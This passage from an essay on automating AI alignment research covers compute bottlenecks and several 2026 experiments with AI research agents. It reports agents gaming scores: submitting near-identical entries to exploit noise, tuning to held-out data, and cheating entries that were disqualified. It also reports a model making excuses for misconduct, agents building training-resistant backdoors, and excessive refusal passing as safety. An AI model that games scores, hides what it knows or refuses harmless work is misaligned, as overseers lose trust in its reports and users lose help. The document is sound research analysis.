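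Whitfill and Wu then tried a different measure of compute. As models grow, an experiment on a model of the newest size needs more compute, so a company with ten times the chips may be able to run no more of these experiments than before. They therefore replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. Better algorithms don't raise this number, because they reduce the compute needed for training and for experiments by the same proportion. Their estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the case in which labour and experiments are needed in fixed proportions and extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

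The data are thin, with only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and staff figures that include people who do no research. No company publishes its research compute, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI's spending on research compute was a third of its spending on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. The number of frontier experiments is therefore the same in every year by assumption. They acknowledge in a footnote that if the ratio has changed a lot, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

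Past growth in compute is a reason to doubt that σ is low when K stands for raw compute. Gan cites a doubling every six months for training compute since the early 2010s, and at that rate compute would have grown about 17-million-fold in twelve years. With σ = 0.5 and a = 0.5 at the start of that period, that growth could at most have doubled the pace of research, which few people in the field would accept. The objection is weaker if experiments had to grow along with the models, because then the number of useful experiments hardly rose.

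Even with a fixed recipe, researchers might get around the compute limit by learning about large models from small ones, a possibility Whitfill and Wu allow for. If an experiment at a thousandth of the frontier's size is just as informative, the same chips can run a thousand times as many experiments. Agents that got better at this extrapolation would have the same effect as adding compute. Chan and colleagues note that people can already extrapolate some results from very small models. They call the evidence on compute mixed, and Cunningham and colleagues call the estimates of σ inconclusive. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI saying much the same, though Epoch finds it telling that inputs in other parts of the economy often complement each other.

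AI researchers are also divided. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of them, from leading companies, universities and elsewhere, in August and September 2025. Compute came up as a limit on automation in 11 interviews and data in 5. Some interviewees saw the compute shortage as an engineering problem that more investment would solve, and others as a physical barrier to explosive growth. The 25 came from 182 people invited, so the sample isn't representative.

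OpenAI's records can't settle the question either. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. But use of agents and available compute both increased over the same period, so the rise could have come from either. To separate the two effects, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company randomly vary how much labour and compute its teams get. An easier option would be to ask managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

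### Whether compute holds back capability research more

People who are hopeful about automation argue that a shortage of compute favours alignment research over capability research. Capability research needs enormous experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went on experiments and only 10% on the final training runs of the models it released. Much alignment research needs little compute, and conceptual work needs almost none, so alignment research has a higher a in the production function. If capability research has a = 0.5, alignment research has a = 0.9 and σ is 0.5 for both, a hundredfold increase in labour speeds up capability research 2.0 times and alignment research 9.2 times.

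Some alignment experiments do need this little compute. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that would fix faults such as deception in small models. Each attempt got about 30 minutes on a single data-centre chip, which costs a few dollars to rent. Human researchers in the study earned $150 an hour for up to eight hours to come up with an idea, whereas an agent costs about $4 an hour to run. When people do this kind of research, nearly all the money goes on labour, so a is close to 1.

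The size of the advantage depends on σ. The table shows how much research speeds up with 100 times the labour and the same compute, in a field that depends heavily on compute and in one that depends mostly on labour.

| σ | Speed-up at a = 0.5 | Speed-up at a = 0.9 | Advantage of the labour-heavy field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 9.2 | 4.6 times |
| 1 | 10 | 63 | 6.3 times |
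| 2.58 | 35 | 85 | 2.4 times |

The labour-heavy field gains the largest advantage at intermediate values of σ. If σ is near zero, as in Whitfill and Wu's frontier estimate, neither field speeds up. If σ is well above 1, labour replaces compute so easily that capability research speeds up too. A large advantage for alignment therefore depends on compute being a real but not severe bottleneck.

The main objection is that the most important alignment experiments will need more compute than those run so far. Chen and colleagues worked mostly with models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the systems that worry people. Mythos 5's misconduct appeared many hours into a difficult task, so testing a fix for it would require running a frontier model on long tasks repeatedly. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, can need even more compute. Anthropic's researchers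 wrote in 2024 that finding all the concepts inside Claude 3 Sonnet would take much more compute than training the model had. Anthropic has also long argued that it must build frontier models to do safety research on them. If serious alignment work has a = 0.5, it speeds up 2.0 times, the same as capability research.

Some experiments also take a long time no matter how many chips are available. Chan and colleagues estimate that frontier training runs take three months or more. If researchers can test an alignment method properly only by training a new frontier model with it, nine months allow at most three attempts in a row. This limit matters a great deal for finding out how a hidden aim arises during training, but less for methods that change a finished model, which is how developers have repaired many faults so far.

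The advantage also assumes that agents are equally useful in both fields. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, and much alignment work is hard to check. Suppose agents multiply effective labour by 100 in capability research but only by 5 in alignment research, because people have to judge so much of the work. With a = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, alignment research then speeds up 3.6 times instead of 9.2. If agents only double effective alignment labour, alignment research speeds up 1.8 times, which is less than the speedup in capability research with a = 0.5.

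A company can, however, ease the compute limit on safety research by moving compute from capability research. If Gan's hypothetical developer moved 5 percentage points of its compute this way, the safety share would double to 10%, and the capability share would fall only from 50% to 45%. With σ = 0.5, a = 0.5 and 100 times the labour in both fields, the speed-up would rise from 2.0 to 3.9 for safety research and fall from 2.0 to 1.8 for capability research. Because alignment research starts from such a small share, compute limits it only as long as the company allows. This reallocation wouldn't shorten a training run or make the results easier to judge, and it depends on the company's priorities, which are the weak point of the whole plan.

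### What nine months would buy

Some forecasters expect a critical period of 6 to 12 months. In nine months, a 2.0-fold speedup would yield 1.5 years of work at the earlier pace, and a 9.2-fold speedup would yield 6.9 years. The field has had serious funding for only about a decade, so 6.9 years of work would be a great deal of progress, while 1.5 years would be a useful head start at best.

But the length of the window depends on how much capability research speeds up. Suppose dangerous systems are 18 months of capability research away at the human pace. If AI makes that research go 2.0 times as fast, they arrive in nine months, and alignment research that goes 9.2 times as fast completes 6.9 years of human-pace work by then. If capability research also goes 9.2 times as fast, the two speed-ups cancel out, as in the earlier example of a company with 100 researchers.

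If dangerous systems are W years away at the old pace, and capability research speeds up C times and alignment research A times, then before those systems arrive, alignment research does as much work as it would have done in W × A/C years at the old pace. A alone is therefore a poor guide to how prepared a company will be. A company is better prepared if alignment research goes twice as fast and capability research 1.2 times as fast than if both go ten times as fast. If alignment research goes 2.0 times as fast and capability research 9.2 times as fast, 18 months of preparation shrink to about four.

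Estimates of C vary widely. Forethought estimates that fully automating AI research would initially raise the pace of software progress to 2 to 32 times that of 2020–2024, with a median of 8. At the median, systems that were 18 months away would arrive in a little over two months. Chan and colleagues expect progress to keep accelerating after full automation if no other bottleneck appears. Based on historical data, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before, and progress would be ten times as fast as now after about a year and a half.

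Cunningham and colleagues don't think improvements in AI are yet enough to keep AI progress accelerating without any growth in staff or chips. They measure capability with an index that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, and calculate that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Even if Anthropic's staff were right about their fourfold gain, that would be only about 9% a point. Meeting the threshold over the same period would have taken roughly a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the return on each point is probably rising, so they don't rule out reaching the threshold soon.

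If compute holds capability research back as much as Whitfill and Wu's frontier estimate suggests, C will stay low and the window will stay long, which helps alignment even if A is also low. A shortage of chips is therefore better for the plan than most forecasts of huge AI workforces imply. The plan would suffer most if C rose while A didn't, as in Gan's scenario, where better models speed up only capability research. If safety research there turned out less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no division of the chips could keep both the monthly risk under the cap and the delay within the year that Gan allows.

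## What automated researchers have achieved on problems with a score

Anthropic published two experiments in 2026 that tested how much AI agents can speed up alignment research. In each, the agents worked on an alignment problem with a score, and their results competed with those of human researchers.

### Teaching a strong model with a weak one

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The first experiment, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* in April, studies this problem. Researchers have no such systems to practise on, so a small model stands in for the human supervisor and a larger one for the superhuman system. The small model labels examples, making many mistakes, and the larger model trains on those labels. The larger model may learn to copy the mistakes, but it may also outperform the small model, because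 its earlier training covered much of the subject and it needs the labels mainly to identify the task.

The score, performance gap recovered (PGR), compares three results on the same test questions:

PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score after training on correct labels − weak teacher's score)

Suppose the weak teacher answers 60% of the questions correctly, and the student would answer 80% correctly if it trained on correct labels. If the student reaches 64.6% after training on the teacher's labels, it has recovered 4.6 points of the 20-point gap, for a PGR of 0.23. If it reaches 79.4%, its PGR is 0.97. A negative PGR means that the student did worse than its teacher.

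Wen and colleagues used two open Qwen models, a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. Both are small enough for a training run to take less than two hours. The models had to judge which of two chat replies people prefer, whether a solution to a maths problem is correct, and whether a piece of code is correct. For each task, some test questions came from the same source as the training data and others from a different or harder source. The team also removed patterns that would give the answers away, for example by making correct and incorrect programs equally common at every level of difficulty.

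Two members of the team then spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers on the chat task:

- training the student on all of the teacher's labels;
- training it only on the labels the teacher was confident about;
- drawing answers out of the student's own knowledge, without the teacher;
- training the student to write critiques that help the teacher judge.

The best of these reached a PGR of 0.23.

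The team next gave the same problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own sandbox, a closed environment for writing code and training models. The agents shared a forum for their findings and a store for their code. The sandboxes contained no correct labels for the students' training data or the test questions. To score a method, an agent sent its predictions to a separate server, which returned a PGR, with no limit on submissions. Nobody told the agents what steps to follow.

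After five days and 800 hours of combined work, the agents' best method had a PGR of 0.97. The work cost about $18,000 in model use and computing power, or $22 per agent-hour.

The agents chose their methods partly by looking at scores on the test questions, so the 0.97 score is somewhat inflated. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set served as a validation set, the data researchers use to choose between methods before a final test. The agents also found ways to cheat, though Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team detected and disqualified the entries that cheated.

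### How much of the gain came from people

The team started each agent with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as trying tools for studying a model's internals or giving some training examples more weight than others. Nine agents run without these directions soon settled on a few similar ideas, such as self-training, where a model learns from its own predictions. They made slower progress and finished with a PGR a little under 0.7, almost three times the human result.

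A few vague sentences from people raised PGR by roughly 0.3. More detailed guidance hurt performance in the team's preliminary tests. Agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing did worse than agents without one, because the sequence led them to run full experiments before doing a quick check of the assumption behind an idea. Agents also did much worse when Claude drew up a long list of specific ideas for them in advance, many of which sounded principled but didn't work.

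The post *takes on automating alignment* also questions the comparison with people, suggesting that humans could have beaten the agents if they had run as many experiments. This is plausible, because the two researchers worked 14 person-days in total, or about 112 hours at eight hours a day, while the agents worked 800 hours. The researchers also spent their time tuning existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. But at $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid human researchers in its second experiment, 112 hours would cost $16,800, close to the agents' total cost. Even if the agents are no better than people hour for hour, a developer can buy about seven times as many agent hours for the same money and run them in parallel.

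### One of the discovered methods

Most of the agents' methods were simple enough for the team to understand, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. One of the stranger methods keeps a training example only if the teacher's label for it agrees with the teacher's labels for other texts that the strong model represents similarly. A more conventional method, the EM posterior, had a PGR of 0.78. It assumes that the teacher's labels are sometimes wrong and estimates when to trust them. EM stands for expectation-maximisation, a statistical technique that alternates between estimating hidden facts, here the correct answers, and estimating how the visible evidence depends on them.

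1. Ask the strong model, before any training, which of two replies is better. Use several wordings and show the replies in both orders, to average out quirks of phrasing. With three wordings this gives six opinions.
2. For each pair of replies, record how confident the teacher is, which way the strong model leans, how much its opinions vary, and whether it agrees with the teacher.
3. Use these features to estimate how often the teacher errs on pairs of that kind. There are no correct answers to compare with, so choose the error rates that make the teacher's actual labels most probable.
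4. Combine the strong model's opinion with the teacher's label, giving the label less weight where the teacher seems unreliable.
5. Train the strong model on the combined estimates. Use its new predictions to estimate the teacher's error rates again, and repeat steps 4 and 5 once.

A made-up case shows what the fourth step does. Suppose the strong model thinks there is an 80% chance that reply A is better, but the teacher has picked B. On pairs like this one, the teacher picks B 70% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is. By Bayes' rule, the probability that B is better is

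(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.14 / 0.46 ≈ 0.30

The student therefore trains on a 30% probability that B is better, even though the teacher chose B. If the teacher were much more reliable on such pairs, choosing B 95% of the time when B is better and 5% of the time when A is better, that probability would be about 83%, and the student would mostly follow the teacher.

The method can work only if the strong model's predictions before training are informative. If they are close to random guesses, the fourth step has little information for correcting the teacher's mistakes.

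### Whether the methods work elsewhere

Wen and colleagues took two methods that the agents had found on the chat task and applied them to maths and code, changing only the settings. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, about double the best human-tuned result for code. The other had a PGR of 0.75 on maths but made performance on code worse. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained judgements, which are much poorer for code than for maths.

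On maths and code, methods that exploited accidental patterns in the data also did well on test questions from a different source. Agents can therefore pass the usual check for overfitting with a method that has learned nothing useful, and Wen and colleagues recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

The team also used one method, the EM posterior, on Anthropic's production systems to train Claude Sonnet 4 to judge the helpfulness of chat replies. The result was 0.5 points better on a held-out evaluation, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical post identifies it as the EM posterior, so the method that reached 0.97 may still be untested at this scale. The strong model's untrained preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they asked for those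 preferences badly, since they tried only a forced choice between A and B and never let the model reason first.

The experiment has not yet raised the achievable standard for any system that people use, though a single failed transfer doesn't show that the approach can't work on large models. Ideas may not transfer between small and large models in either direction. Methods based on reinforcement learning, for example, mostly failed on the small models, perhaps because those models weren't capable enough to benefit.

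Even a PGR of 1 would leave open much of the problem that the experiment imitates. It would mean that weak supervision had worked as well as correct labels, but only on questions where people already have those labels. The four-billion-parameter student also presumably has no hidden aim that would make it resist its teacher. Still, Anthropic chose the problem because a general method for getting good work out of a strong model with weak supervision could help train agents on fuzzier research tasks, which people can't score reliably.

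### Repairing ten known failures

The second experiment, published in August, was closer to everyday alignment work. Chen and colleagues asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to remove ten faults from small open models, one fault at a time.

| Failure | What a model with the fault does | Test the agents never saw |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | Repeated pushback based on false premises |
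| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | A different family of disguises |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | Agents that use tools |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | New text-adventure games |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | Checking summaries against their sources |
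| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Scenes with two people in new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | Cases under European data-protection law |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for what the user wants | Games that set reward against ethics |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Science questions |

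Four agents first surveyed the published research on the fault. Five researcher agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the other agents' results, chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing how it performed. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, read the code and blocked methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. If the monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate evaluator for scoring.

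For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. On one hallucination benchmark, the untrained model scored 0.577, so a method that raised this to 0.8 would close (0.8 − 0.577) / (1 − 0.577), or 53%, of the gap. Each fault had three to five such benchmarks, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the shares, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. The geometric mean is low if any share is very low, so an agent couldn't get a high score by fixing only the easy benchmarks. If a method closes 90%, 40% and 10% of three gaps, the ordinary average is 47% and the geometric mean is 33%. If it closes 90% of each of two gaps and none of the third, the average is 60% and the geometric mean is zero.

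When Chen and colleagues had a team of agents work on prompt injection with only one benchmark, the best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12% on the other. The researchers repeated the test on jailbreaks with three teams, each working on a different benchmark. Every team improved the score on its own benchmark, but on average the winning methods gave almost no improvement on benchmarks they weren't developed on.

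According to Anthropic, the best methods from the main runs closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% of the gap. On all ten faults, the method that topped the agents' leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the unseen test. The improvement carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

### What the scores leave out

To exclude methods that damaged a model's general abilities, the researchers tested every trained model on general knowledge, school maths and following instructions. But they rejected a method only if the 95% confidence interval for its score lay entirely below the interval for the untrained model. With only 200 to 300 questions per test, a method could pass despite a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. The winning methods made the models worse at following instructions on all ten faults, and on five of them the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. Chen and colleagues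 write that the check rules out a collapse in abilities but doesn't show that they are unchanged. A company would hesitate to release a model that had become ten points worse at following instructions, so for some faults the agents may have achieved part of the improvement by making the model less useful.

Chen and colleagues also tested the winners with Petri, an open-source tool for automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as both auditor and judge, and scored the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 (safest) to 10. This is the cleanest test in the study, because the agents had not optimised for these audits in the main runs and the researchers had not used the audits to pick the winners. The trained models were safer than the untrained ones on almost every fault.

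The size of the improvement varied a lot. In three-turn audits, where a perfect score is 1, the score for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1, which is 86% of the distance to a perfect score. The score for deception fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28% of the distance, although the agents' best method had closed 82% of the gap on the deception benchmarks. On the benchmarks alone, the two faults looked about equally well repaired.

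Higher benchmark scores also stopped leading to better audit results. For both faults, a method from the middle of the agents' leaderboard did as well, or nearly as well, in the audits as the winner. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each fault, so they can't say whether the benefit levels off. If it does, one reason may be that small models can't become much safer in half an hour of training. Another may be that raising benchmark scores beyond a certain point doesn't make models safer, in which case using more agents to search for methods wouldn't help until someone supplied better benchmarks.

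### The comparison with experienced researchers

The second experiment compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours per idea to propose a training method, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. Anthropic's team implemented the ideas and trained each model three times. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

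The contest was uneven because the agents saw a score after every attempt, while the humans submitted a written proposal and never saw one. The humans therefore could not fix a bad setting or drop an idea that failed. This lack of feedback probably explains why, on three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. The score is a geometric mean, so an untested method that improves all but one benchmark still scores zero.

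The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were lucky. If 150 methods were equally good and each measured score had a random error with a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high on average. Luck inflates the human ideas' scores less, because each score is averaged over three training runs and there were only about four ideas per fault to choose from. The unseen tests and audits show that the agents' methods work, but their margin over the human ideas is probably smaller than it looks.

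In Anthropic's results on deception, the size of the agents' lead over humans depends heavily on the comparison. Anthropic's chart shows 85% for the agents, averaged over the best methods from several runs, and 20% for the six humans who worked on deception, averaged over their proposals. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, which must therefore have closed roughly 60 to 70% of the gap without any test runs.

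The best human idea and the agents' best method for deception use the same principle. Both train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. The human focused the training on prompts where the model had given in. The agents added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true or false, so that the model would learn to correct false statements without contradicting true ones.

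Chen and colleagues don't consider this a fair comparison either. They think the result supports a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods.

### Whether agents still need human ideas

Chen and colleagues then tested whether human ideas would improve the agents' results. In 30 runs, the agents began by implementing one human idea and then tried to improve on it. In another 30, they chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Giving each agent in a team of five a different human idea did not help either. These teams began with more varied methods than the others, but the extra variety disappeared after about 20 attempts, and the unguided teams finished slightly ahead.

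This seems to contradict the April experiment, where different starting directions made a large difference. The type of guidance may partly explain the discrepancy. The April directions were vague, while the human ideas in August were detailed recipes, and the April team had found that detailed ideas prepared in advance did harm. The August agents were also newer models and began with a literature survey, which the April agents didn't have.

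Chen and colleagues caution that their test doesn't show whether human ideas help, because the survey gave every run access to published human research. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Without the survey or internet access, agents closed 21% of the sycophancy gap, compared with 29% for agents that had the survey but no internet access. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be due to chance.

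This bears on the view that alignment lacks ideas more than labour. In the August experiment, the agents mostly took known ideas and tuned them well, which is useful wherever a good enough idea has already been published. Agents can also be pushed to be more original. Chen and colleagues ran two searches in which a judge model rejected any proposal that wasn't surprising enough given the existing research. By the judges' ratings, the winning methods became more original than the human ideas. In the audits, the more original method for power seeking was far safer than the ordinary one, but the more original method for sycophancy was barely better than no training.

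Human ideas seem to matter more when there is no ready-made score. *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) studied agents that create benchmarks and found that people still play a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with the ideas. This fits Cotton-Barratt's view of benchmark design as conceptual research. In Anthropic's experiments, people had already done that design work. Before admitting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its questions and 25 model answers to check that the labels were right and that the benchmark provoked the fault.

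### Larger models and several faults at once

Repairing one fault at a time does not show whether the repair causes another. To find out, Chen and colleagues gave teams of 12 agents a week each to work on two much larger open models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. This time the agents optimised the models' scores on the audit itself, which covered ten kinds of harm in 548 conversations. The researchers rejected any model that got significantly worse on even one kind of harm, refused more harmless requests, talked more often about being tested or stopped making sense.

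Both models improved on all ten kinds of harm. The average audit score (10 is worst) fell from 6.2 to 4.9 for the smaller model and from 6.5 to 4.3 for the larger one. The agents working on the smaller model found their best version on the last day. Those working on the larger model submitted 112 versions in the last 80 hours without beating their earlier best.

Making the models refuse more would have raised the scores further. The highest-scoring version of the 32-billion-parameter model scored more than twice as high as the best accepted version, but it refused many more harmless requests. Excessive refusal accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections in that run. If the researchers had not thought to check for it beforehand, they would have mistaken a much less helpful model for a much safer one.

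These runs also needed far more compute. Each agent had eight data-centre chips for the whole week, so a run could use about 16,000 chip-hours, compared with 75 for training 150 small models for half an hour each. This supports the suspicion that the main experiment's low compute use is a poor guide to alignment work on larger systems. Chen and colleagues expect feedback to slow further for faults that appear only over days of work.

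### A weaker model trains a stronger one

In the trial closest to the bootstrapping plan, Chen and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on Epoch AI's index of general capability and Opus 4.8 scores 158, so the researcher was slightly weaker than the model it was training. The early version had already received some training on alignment-related data, but not most of the alignment training Anthropic gives its products.

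Sonnet 5 had to address all ten faults together, under the same kinds of checks as in the runs on larger models. It could only create training data, not invent new training methods. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

It did so with about 2,400 training examples, made from simple templates and public datasets. In published recipes, Tülu 3, an open model, used roughly 300,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and Llama 2-Chat used more than 1.4 million human comparisons. Anthropic calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its own alignment procedure. This ratio favors Sonnet 5, because production training has to cover much more than the ten faults the audit measured.

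The 65% is also a less demanding result than the small models' audit results, because Sonnet 5 worked directly to raise the audit score and the reported figure is the best of more than 50 attempts. For the small models, the audit was a final test that played no part in the search. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer might well want to do. Such an audit might also miss the kind of fault that Mythos 5 showed in July, many hours into a difficult task.

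Even so, the trial is the best evidence so far that a model can do some of the work of aligning a slightly stronger one. If the result holds up, agents could do in days what now takes a large production process, and a developer's human researchers could turn to other problems.

The important comparison for the gap is between 65% and 72%. Sonnet 5 came close to the standard that Anthropic's existing methods had achieved but did not exceed it. Reaching that standard with fewer resources helps a developer keep up with frequent new models. But the required standard rises with capability, so to close the gap, automated researchers would have to beat existing methods on measures broad enough to be evidence about real use. None of the experiments has shown this for a frontier model.

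### Checks by other teams

Chen and colleagues have narrowed their claim since August. They first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. In the later version, they dropped "reliably" from the title and limited the claim to "well-characterized" failures, meaning those that existing benchmarks or audits can measure.

No outside group appears to have repeated either experiment in full, although Anthropic has released the code for both. The closest independent evidence comes from Arcadia Impact's alignment team, which described three of its own runs in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*. In each, four to six Claude agents competed for the highest score, typically for about 16 hours, and produced a couple of hundred submissions.

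In the first run, the agents had to teach a model made-up groups of concepts, such as red, dog and triangle, so that, given some members of a group, it could supply the rest. The score rose steadily, but a closer look revealed problems in a run that the researcher in charge had thought went well. One agent had repeatedly submitted near-identical versions to exploit noise in the score. Another had dropped its own work to copy a competitor, and a third had ignored the practice score and tuned its work directly to the held-out score.

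Another task was to install a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) that further training would not remove. The agents reached the maximum score almost at once, so they designed harder tests, improved their methods against those, and eventually found a backdoor that survived. The team considers this by far its most successful run. When it repeated the run with one agent fewer, the agents again noticed that the score was useless and built stronger tests.

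The repeat makes luck a less likely explanation, and the result is evidence against the expectation that agents can only improve a score that people have set. The agents also did some of the evaluation design, which Wen and colleagues see as the new bottleneck. But the task still had a fairly clear goal, since a backdoor either survives further training or doesn't. People also had to confirm that the agents' tests were sound, which was difficult because the agents' descriptions of their work became increasingly unintelligible during the run.

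## Research that has no score

In nearly all of these experiments, people had decided how to score the work before the agents started. Even when agents built their own backdoor tests, it was clear what a good result would look like. Much alignment research has no such target. Carlsmith sorts research domains into three kinds by how people can judge the work.

In a "number-go-up" domain, a quantitative measure settles whether the work succeeded. Reducing sycophancy is such a task once somebody builds a benchmark for it. A researcher changes the training, counts how often the model gives in to a user's mistaken belief, and keeps the change if the count falls. In normal science, researchers ask fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed or which explanation fits the data, but further experiments and mathematical checks can correct a wrong answer. In conceptual research,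 people can only think and argue, as they do in philosophy and forecasting.

One project can involve all three. Suppose researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal signals, to detect when the model is lying. The probe's accuracy on a fixed set of statements is a score they can try to raise. They can use normal science to find out whether it detects lying or only a hesitant tone, by getting the model to lie confidently and checking whether the probe still works. But it is a conceptual question whether success on lies that researchers asked for is good evidence about a model that hides its aims on its own initiative, because nobody has a confirmed example of such a model to test.

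Deciding what counts as evidence of scheming is a conceptual problem for the same reason. The researchers who replayed Mythos 5's attack on a real software project called its excuses motivated reasoning. Someone else could read the same transcripts as evidence that the model was concealing what it knew. More replays would help only after both sides agreed which result would distinguish the two readings.

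Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the first two kinds of work. Scientists have often reached agreement where they can experiment, and alignment researchers can experiment on AI systems at computer speed, with full access to the internals. He worries more about conceptual research because experts in philosophy and politics disagree for generations. Philosophers often agree on which arguments are good, though, even when they disagree about the conclusions.

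### Giving agents an open question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research questions without a score. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables has drifted from what the model expects. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 got six days for each question, along with $3,000 for model use, rented chips and open internet access. It couldn't look up the findings. The original authors, who had spent months on the same question, graded the paper it wrote.

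Both papers failed clearly. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the personas paper got a 2 and the other a 1. The engineering went well, though. The agents repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Of the 11 study collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

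The authors also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested them on small datasets, often hand-picked or synthetic, and dropped them when the results were weak. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no signal inside the model could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

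The agents had also received criticism from a separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished draft. It never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again from a different idea. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviews might be good enough to train better researchers. But both papers were bad, so it is unclear whether the reviewer recognised poor work or would have rejected anything.

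The agents dropped their initial marketable claims when the data didn't support them, so the failures don't look like cheating. The software around the model isn't obviously to blame either, because a rerun of the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software, went wrong in much the same way. That agent did find a real-world dataset to work with, but it spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had little left to scale up the one it chose.

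Two questions are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team couldn't test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. More reasoning had already helped, since pilot runs with reasoning switched off produced papers too poor to send to the authors. The study is good evidence about agents in mid-2026 but weaker evidence about later ones.

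### Deciding what to study

The agents in that study were given a question. *Aligning Autoresearch*, a paper from Meta, looks at the earlier step of deciding what is worth measuring. An agent running on Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 designed benchmarks for other research agents. It had ten rounds to build and improve a set of ten tasks. After each round, AI solvers attempted the tasks, and an AI judge checked whether the benchmark was valid, correct, feasible and useful. The judge was necessary because an agent rewarded only for solvers' failures could write broken or impossible tasks.

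Without human direction, the agent produced a benchmark so easy that Claude Opus 5, which had played no part in making it, scored 98 out of 100. The researchers then asked for a benchmark on whether an author's reply to a reviewer resolves the reviewer's criticism. Opus 5 scored 83 on the version made with one sentence of human direction and 66 on the version made with a detailed specification and a hand-picked set of sources. On a benchmark about avoiding research ideas that had already failed, it scored 91 and 84 respectively.

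Advice also helped when the agent got stuck. Its benchmark on bugs that quietly degrade a training run was still too easy after five rounds, so the researchers split the work into two branches. In one branch, a person gave three instructions about how to build the tasks, such as using complete codebases instead of excerpts. Muse Spark scored 64 on that branch's benchmark and 88 on the other branch's.

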